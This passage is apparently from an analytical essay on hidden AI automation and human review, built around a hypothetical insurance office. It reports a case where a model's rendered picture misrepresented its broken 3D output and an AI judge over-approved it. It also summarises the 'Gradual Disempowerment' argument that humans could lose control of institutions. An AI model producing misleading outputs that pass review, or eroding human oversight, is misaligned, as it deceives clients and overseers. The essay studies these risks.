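An outage or a ban can reveal how much people depend on AI, though this again depends on how they used the time it saved. Suppose the insurance company's system fails for a week. If the analysts had used the time to produce more assessments, the number drops from 3,333 to 1,000. If they had kept the time for themselves, they can do the usual 1,000 by hand, provided they still know how, and nobody outside the office notices. If they had spent the time checking drafts, they can also produce the usual number, because they no longer have drafts to check.

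Stock markets are a convenient place to look because exchanges record trades as they happen. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, when investors would have had the most to read. Trading records don't normally show who consulted a chatbot, so the outages revealed a hidden reliance on ChatGPT. But the fall in volume doesn't show whether investors relied on ChatGPT to make decisions or only to summarize the news before they decided for themselves.

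Studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 produced less consistent results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain in the week before and the week after the ban. The Italians' overall output didn't change significantly in quantity or quality, and less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied 88,022 developers around the same ban and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 per cent. It also points out that the Italians in the earlier study closed fewer "issues", the tasks and faults that developers list for a project. A single week may be too short to show the effect, and both studies concern the much weaker models of 2023.

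Researchers could instead ask people to work without AI, but they may struggle to find volunteers. METR reported in February 2026 that many more developers were refusing to join its experiment on AI and productivity because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. If the people who rely most on AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate how much AI speeds up work.

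Complaints about outages are easier to collect but reveal less. Users reported problems with Anthropic's Claude 314,996 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, but a report doesn't show whether the user had to stop working. The insurance company could learn more by switching off its own system for a day and recording the number of assessments and the hours its analysts actually worked.

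### What would give it away

The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI working alone still can't do most freelance projects undetected, because clients would reject the results. But the best success rate rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year, and newer models may do better. The index counts as successes only projects that AI completes without help. If an AI system draws a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place, the project fails, but an architect could move the wall in ten minutes and have an acceptable plan that was almost entirely machine-made. Hidden automation can therefore go well beyond 15.8 per cent of projects if people repair the failures.

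Some failures are also hard to see. For one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was malformed, and the picture, made with an image generator, showed a room that wasn't in the model. A client who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the project. An AI judge rated GPT-5.5's work acceptable almost three times as often as people did, partly because checking it properly requires opening the files in professional software.

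Tasks that only people can do limit how far automation can go, but they can also help to hide it. If surveyors can visit only 1,000 buildings a week, the analysts can't assess more than that, however fast the AI system works. Their output stays the same, so economists won't see a productivity boom.

Competition is a more powerful check. Before the company had AI, an assessment cost $300 in wages, at $75 an hour. It now needs only $90 of labour and $1 of AI, but if the company keeps all 100 analysts to produce 1,000 assessments, it still pays $300 in wages for each. A rival with 30 analysts could charge a third as much and take its customers. The company would then have to cut its price, its staff or both, and those changes would appear in the statistics.

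Freelancers face this pressure directly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, on 49,610 freelancers who used the platform Upwork between 2021 and early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became less predictive of who got hired, and hourly rates became more predictive. If clients increasingly choose on price, a freelancer who saves half her time with AI can't expect to keep that saved time for long.

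Mistakes can also reveal automation, as they did in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. A company that uses the freed time to triple its output is more likely to be exposed this way, because at the same error rate it also sends out three times as many mistakes.

### Where automation could go furthest unseen

Nobody has measured which occupations contain the most hidden automation, so what follows is inference from these limits. Hidden automation could probably go furthest among salaried staff who write documents that few people read closely, in quantities fixed by a rule or routine. A regulator that requires one compliance report a year won't ask for three because reports take less time to write. The number of internal memos, staff appraisals and risk assessments is often fixed in the same way. Staff can't easily turn the time AI saves into more output, so they spend it on leisure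 or checking, and neither shows up in the statistics.

Government offices may be able to hide even more automation. Nobody buys a planning decision or a benefits assessment on an open market, so no rival can offer it at a lower price. Statisticians often value such services by what they cost to provide. By that method, an office that does the same work in a third of the time, with the same staff and budget, shows no gain in productivity.

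Automation would be much harder to hide in freelance design, call centres and consumer apps, because somebody counts the output and customers can go elsewhere. The insurance office is somewhere in between, because its letters are routine and their errors may take years to surface, but competitors can undercut its premiums.

Staff turnover can expose automation even in a protected office. If a tenth of the analysts leave each year, the manager has to decide whether to replace people whose work hardly needs doing. If she replaces them, the office can stay at 100 analysts indefinitely, and AI's share of the work could pass 70 per cent without changing any national figure. If she doesn't, 27 of the 100 posts will be empty after three years, and payroll records by age and occupation would begin to show the decline.

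## Is human review worth keeping, and what makes it work?

The insurance company could keep paying 100 analysts to approve drafts, but it benefits only if their review improves the assessments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with a good AI system than the system would have done alone. Researchers have found the same thing in many other kinds of work, which gives a company a reason to drop the reviewer.

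### People who make a good system worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples.

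People working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the analyst does.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but the pair outperformed either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46). One experiment used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 birds, whereas with the hotel reviews they introduced more errors than they corrected.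 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. The gain on creative tasks (g = 0.19) could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large to attribute to chance.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, so one might have expected newer systems to do better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

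| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the 2026 analysis relies on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Excluding the most unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, so its direction is more certain than its size.

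The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an employer would have to know in advance which would do better. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, so a reviewer who spoils five low-stakes decisions but prevents one disaster could look worse than no reviewer.

Many participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants the right answer after each case. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session without finding out which ones they had got wrong.

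Pairs did somewhat better in studies where people got this feedback, though the difference could be chance. The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers. Pairs with explanations and feedback tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone (g = 0.30), while pairs with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). An explanation may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback lets them find out. But only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and no study compared people with and without feedback while keeping everything else the same.

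If the insurer's system assesses buildings better than the analyst, this research suggests that her review makes the average assessment slightly worse. This is less likely if she knows something the system doesn't, such as which surveyors tend to miss damp.

### What accuracy leaves out

A hundred copies of one model make the same mistakes, so their errors can cluster more than those of a hundred analysts. Suppose the company assesses 10,000 buildings a year and gets 200 of them wrong, whether analysts or the model do the work. The analysts' errors would be scattered around the country because different people make different mistakes. If the model misreads one kind of river map, its 200 errors could all be in the same valley, and the company would pay for them after a single flood.

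Buying a second model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. That pair is an extreme case, but other models also often agreed when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore be harder for another model to catch.

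Another figure is much weaker evidence, though it sounds just as alarming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two people who independently picked probabilities at random would have errors that correlated at 0.75.

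A reviewer protects against shared errors only if she judges independently. If she reads the model's draft first and finds it sensible, she may approve its mistake. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process. In their view, she provides no oversight if she approves outputs as a matter of routine.

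People may also want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to error rates. Experiments on accuracy compare decisions with a right answer, so they can miss cases where the rule itself is unfair. An official who hears a claimant's story may notice the unfairness and make an exception, or refuse to carry out an order she thinks is wrong. This is a good argument for giving officials time to listen and the power to act on what they hear, but it doesn't support a review in which an official approves refusals in ten seconds.

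### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a larger reason to worry about removing people from decisions. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. Governments need taxes from citizens' work, which gives them a reason to listen to citizens. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but a strike has little force if the employer can have machines do the same work.

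If AI replaced most human labour, both kinds of influence would weaken even if no AI system sought power. People might try to protect their position through politics, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to add to the loss of influence, because a company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. They think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

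Continuing the insurer's story shows how this could happen without a dramatic event. The company rearranges its files to suit the system, then asks another system which tasks to automate next. Managers watch for errors for a few years, until the company automates their work too. Slower rivals close. The law still requires human directors, but they ask an AI system how to vote. The company may make fewer mistakes than ever, so anyone who counted only mistakes would miss the change. This scenario is invented and is not evidence that companies will develop this way.

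The incentives the argument describes are plausible, but it is unclear how much they matter. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Legal rights and elections might protect everyone else similarly. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that retired people live in a society that still depends on workers, and nobody has seen a democracy that doesn't. The argument also requires AI to be able to replace people in nearly all cognitive work, which is uncertain.

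Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect that much human work will come to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will still need people, though for a different job. But the number of people in these jobs wouldn't measure their influence. If the insurance company kept all 100 analysts to approve drafts unread, they would keep their wages, and so their influence as customers, but lose their influence over premiums. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore supports keeping people whose refusal to approve a decision would stop it.

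### What one study of conversations measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost influence on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. A Claude model assessed whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

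The study found few severe cases. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because people who later regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

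These low rates are weak evidence that hidden automation is rare, because the study wasn't designed to measure it. Its first step filtered out purely technical uses, and its scale classes help with technical tasks as harmless. If an analyst pasted in a file and sent off the answer without reading it, the study would probably have counted that as no risk.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. If people like systems that encourage them to defer, a company that chooses software based on staff preferences may end up with worse human review.

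### Remedies, and how much support they have

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help people oversee AI agents, but they ran no experiments of their own. Some of the proposals draw on earlier research. They present two as new and report no trials of either: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

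**Judging first** means that the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the AI's. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record of how often the two disagree. But the freelancers in Almog's experiment did this and were still less accurate than the AI. A reviewer who judges first may also cling to a wrong answer. The method takes a lot of time too, since the analyst would have to assess each building herself and could do only a few a week.

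**Making people stop and think.** Mitchell and colleagues use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that require people to think before they accept an answer. For example, a system could ask the analyst what evidence would change her mind, or let her decide when to see its recommendation. But people may dislike the designs that reduce over-reliance, according to early research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A question that appears on every draft could also become one more thing to click through, so it would be better to save such questions for high-stakes decisions.

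Berger and colleagues' results on feedback are tentative, but they fit Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that programmers fixed more silent defects after learning which of their earlier solutions were wrong. An insurer may wait years to find out whether an analyst judged a warehouse's flood risk correctly. To give her feedback sooner, it could have her review old files from before a known flood or fire, with the system's draft attached, and show her the outcome after she decides. This would work only for the kinds of building and damage that appear in the insurer's old claims.

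**Fewer, closer reviews.** Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, while an eight-minute look finds 20 per cent. The analyst can divide her eight hours between the two in several ways.

| What she reviews | Share of all errors she catches |
|---|---|
| All 60 drafts, eight minutes each | 20% |
| 24 drafts chosen at random, 20 minutes each | 32% |
| The 24 riskiest drafts, if they contain 70% of the errors | 56% |
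| The 20 riskiest, if they contain 60% of the errors, and four others at random | 51% |

With these invented numbers, reading a random 40 per cent of the drafts properly catches more errors than glancing at all of them. Glancing would be better if it caught more than 32 per cent of errors. If the company read only a sample, it would have to stop claiming that an analyst reviews every assessment.

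*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how such work feels. In workshops, four small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were meant to help design an interface, so they don't show which approach caught more errors.

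**AI that directs attention.** An AI system would probably rank the drafts to identify the riskiest. If it tends to miss the same kinds of error as the drafting system, it will rank some of the worst drafts as safe. The table includes four random drafts to catch this. In this example, 2 per cent of all drafts are wrong, so one analyst would find an error among her random drafts only about once in five weeks. A hundred analysts together would find almost four a day, enough to reveal a pattern fairly quickly.

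**Workload, breaks and rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The experiments with simulated aircraft give some indirect support for rotation, because people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But the participants did not rotate between tasks, and the sessions were short. The case for limiting workload is simpler, because even a motivated reviewer cannot do 20 hours of review in an eight-hour day.

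**Practice without AI.** An analyst who worked without the system one day in ten would assess two buildings that day instead of approving 60 drafts. With 100 analysts, the company would lose a tenth of its reviewing time but gain 20 independent assessments a day to compare with the system's drafts. The analysts would also be better prepared for an outage. Bainbridge's argument about skills supports this, but the research on radiation planning and programming doesn't show how much practice people need.

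The effect of accountability depends on what reviewers are held accountable for. Almog's freelancers became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they accepted the AI's advice. Reviewers have a reason to check the advice if they are judged on the quality of their decisions, but if they are judged on looking independent, they have a reason to change things. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets that reward volume and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. An insurer could prevent that conflict of interest by keeping its reviewers out of the sales team's bonus scheme.

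### Making the job worth doing

Reviewing can be dull even with a good interface and enough time. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a light load by the analyst's standards.

The tutors still found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers then changed the interface in six ways. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to examine made the work more stimulating, and they liked a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. Neither change showed them whether their comments mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once.

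Eight tutors on one course can't show how reviewers behave in general, and the study examined how the work felt rather than how many errors they caught. But it suggests a simple improvement. If the analyst corrects the same mistake about flood walls three times, somebody could fix the system and tell her, because she has little reason to keep making corrections if the company ignores them.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think reviewers will simply get used to AI, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise, and she has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This argument is convincing for agents that perform long tasks, but less so for a two-page letter, which an analyst can read at her own pace if the company gives her the time.

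### Saying that the machine decides

If a company can't make its review work, it could say openly that a machine makes the decision and accept responsibility for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of human-AI experiments is an example. AI agents screened 15,495 records, which would have taken a person about 13 working weeks at two minutes each, then read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers describe each step and take full responsibility for the conclusions.

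The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, and they call this a sanity check, not proof that the agents are reliable. A model from another company also rechecked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no mistakes. Even if that model missed nothing, a sample of 30 is small enough that almost one paper in ten overall could still contain errors. Readers can work this out and decide how far to trust the results because they know which work people did and which work AI did.

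The insurance company could similarly state in its letters that an AI system set the premium and that a named person will reconsider it on request. The company would lose the appearance of expert attention, but it could move most of its analysts from the approval queue to testing, difficult cases and appeals.

A company probably won't volunteer that it uses AI, since Schilke and Reimann found that people trust those who disclose their use of AI less. Disclosure also doesn't improve the decisions. To improve them, the company needs a reason to care about its mistakes, which liability can provide, but only if the people harmed make claims. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses loans, each wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,000, and one in 20 of those applicants successfully claims that amount. The bank then pays an average of $50 for each wrong refusal, so it has little reason to spend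 more than that to prevent one.

A court could multiply the compensation by 20, but this would be harder for health insurance denials, which patients rarely appeal. A regulator could instead examine a random sample of refusals. If 10 out of 500 were wrong, and the bank had made 50,000 refusals that year, the regulator could estimate that about 1,000 were wrong and charge the bank $1 million. The true number could plausibly be from about 500 to 1,800, so the regulator might want a larger sample before charging the bank. The bank could then decide whether people, software or a better model would prevent the most errors for the money.

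Money is a poor remedy for some mistakes. No payment undoes a wrong dose of radiation, and the same error repeated across many decisions could cost an insurer more than it owns. A person should still review such decisions before they take effect if tests show that she catches dangerous errors, even if she also wrongly changes a few harmless decisions. Green's proposal to make agencies prove that their oversight works would help identify these cases.

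A company could have analysts examine some files and leave others to the system, then state in each decision letter whether an analyst examined the file or only the system did. A claim of human review would then be informative, provided the company kept records to back it up.
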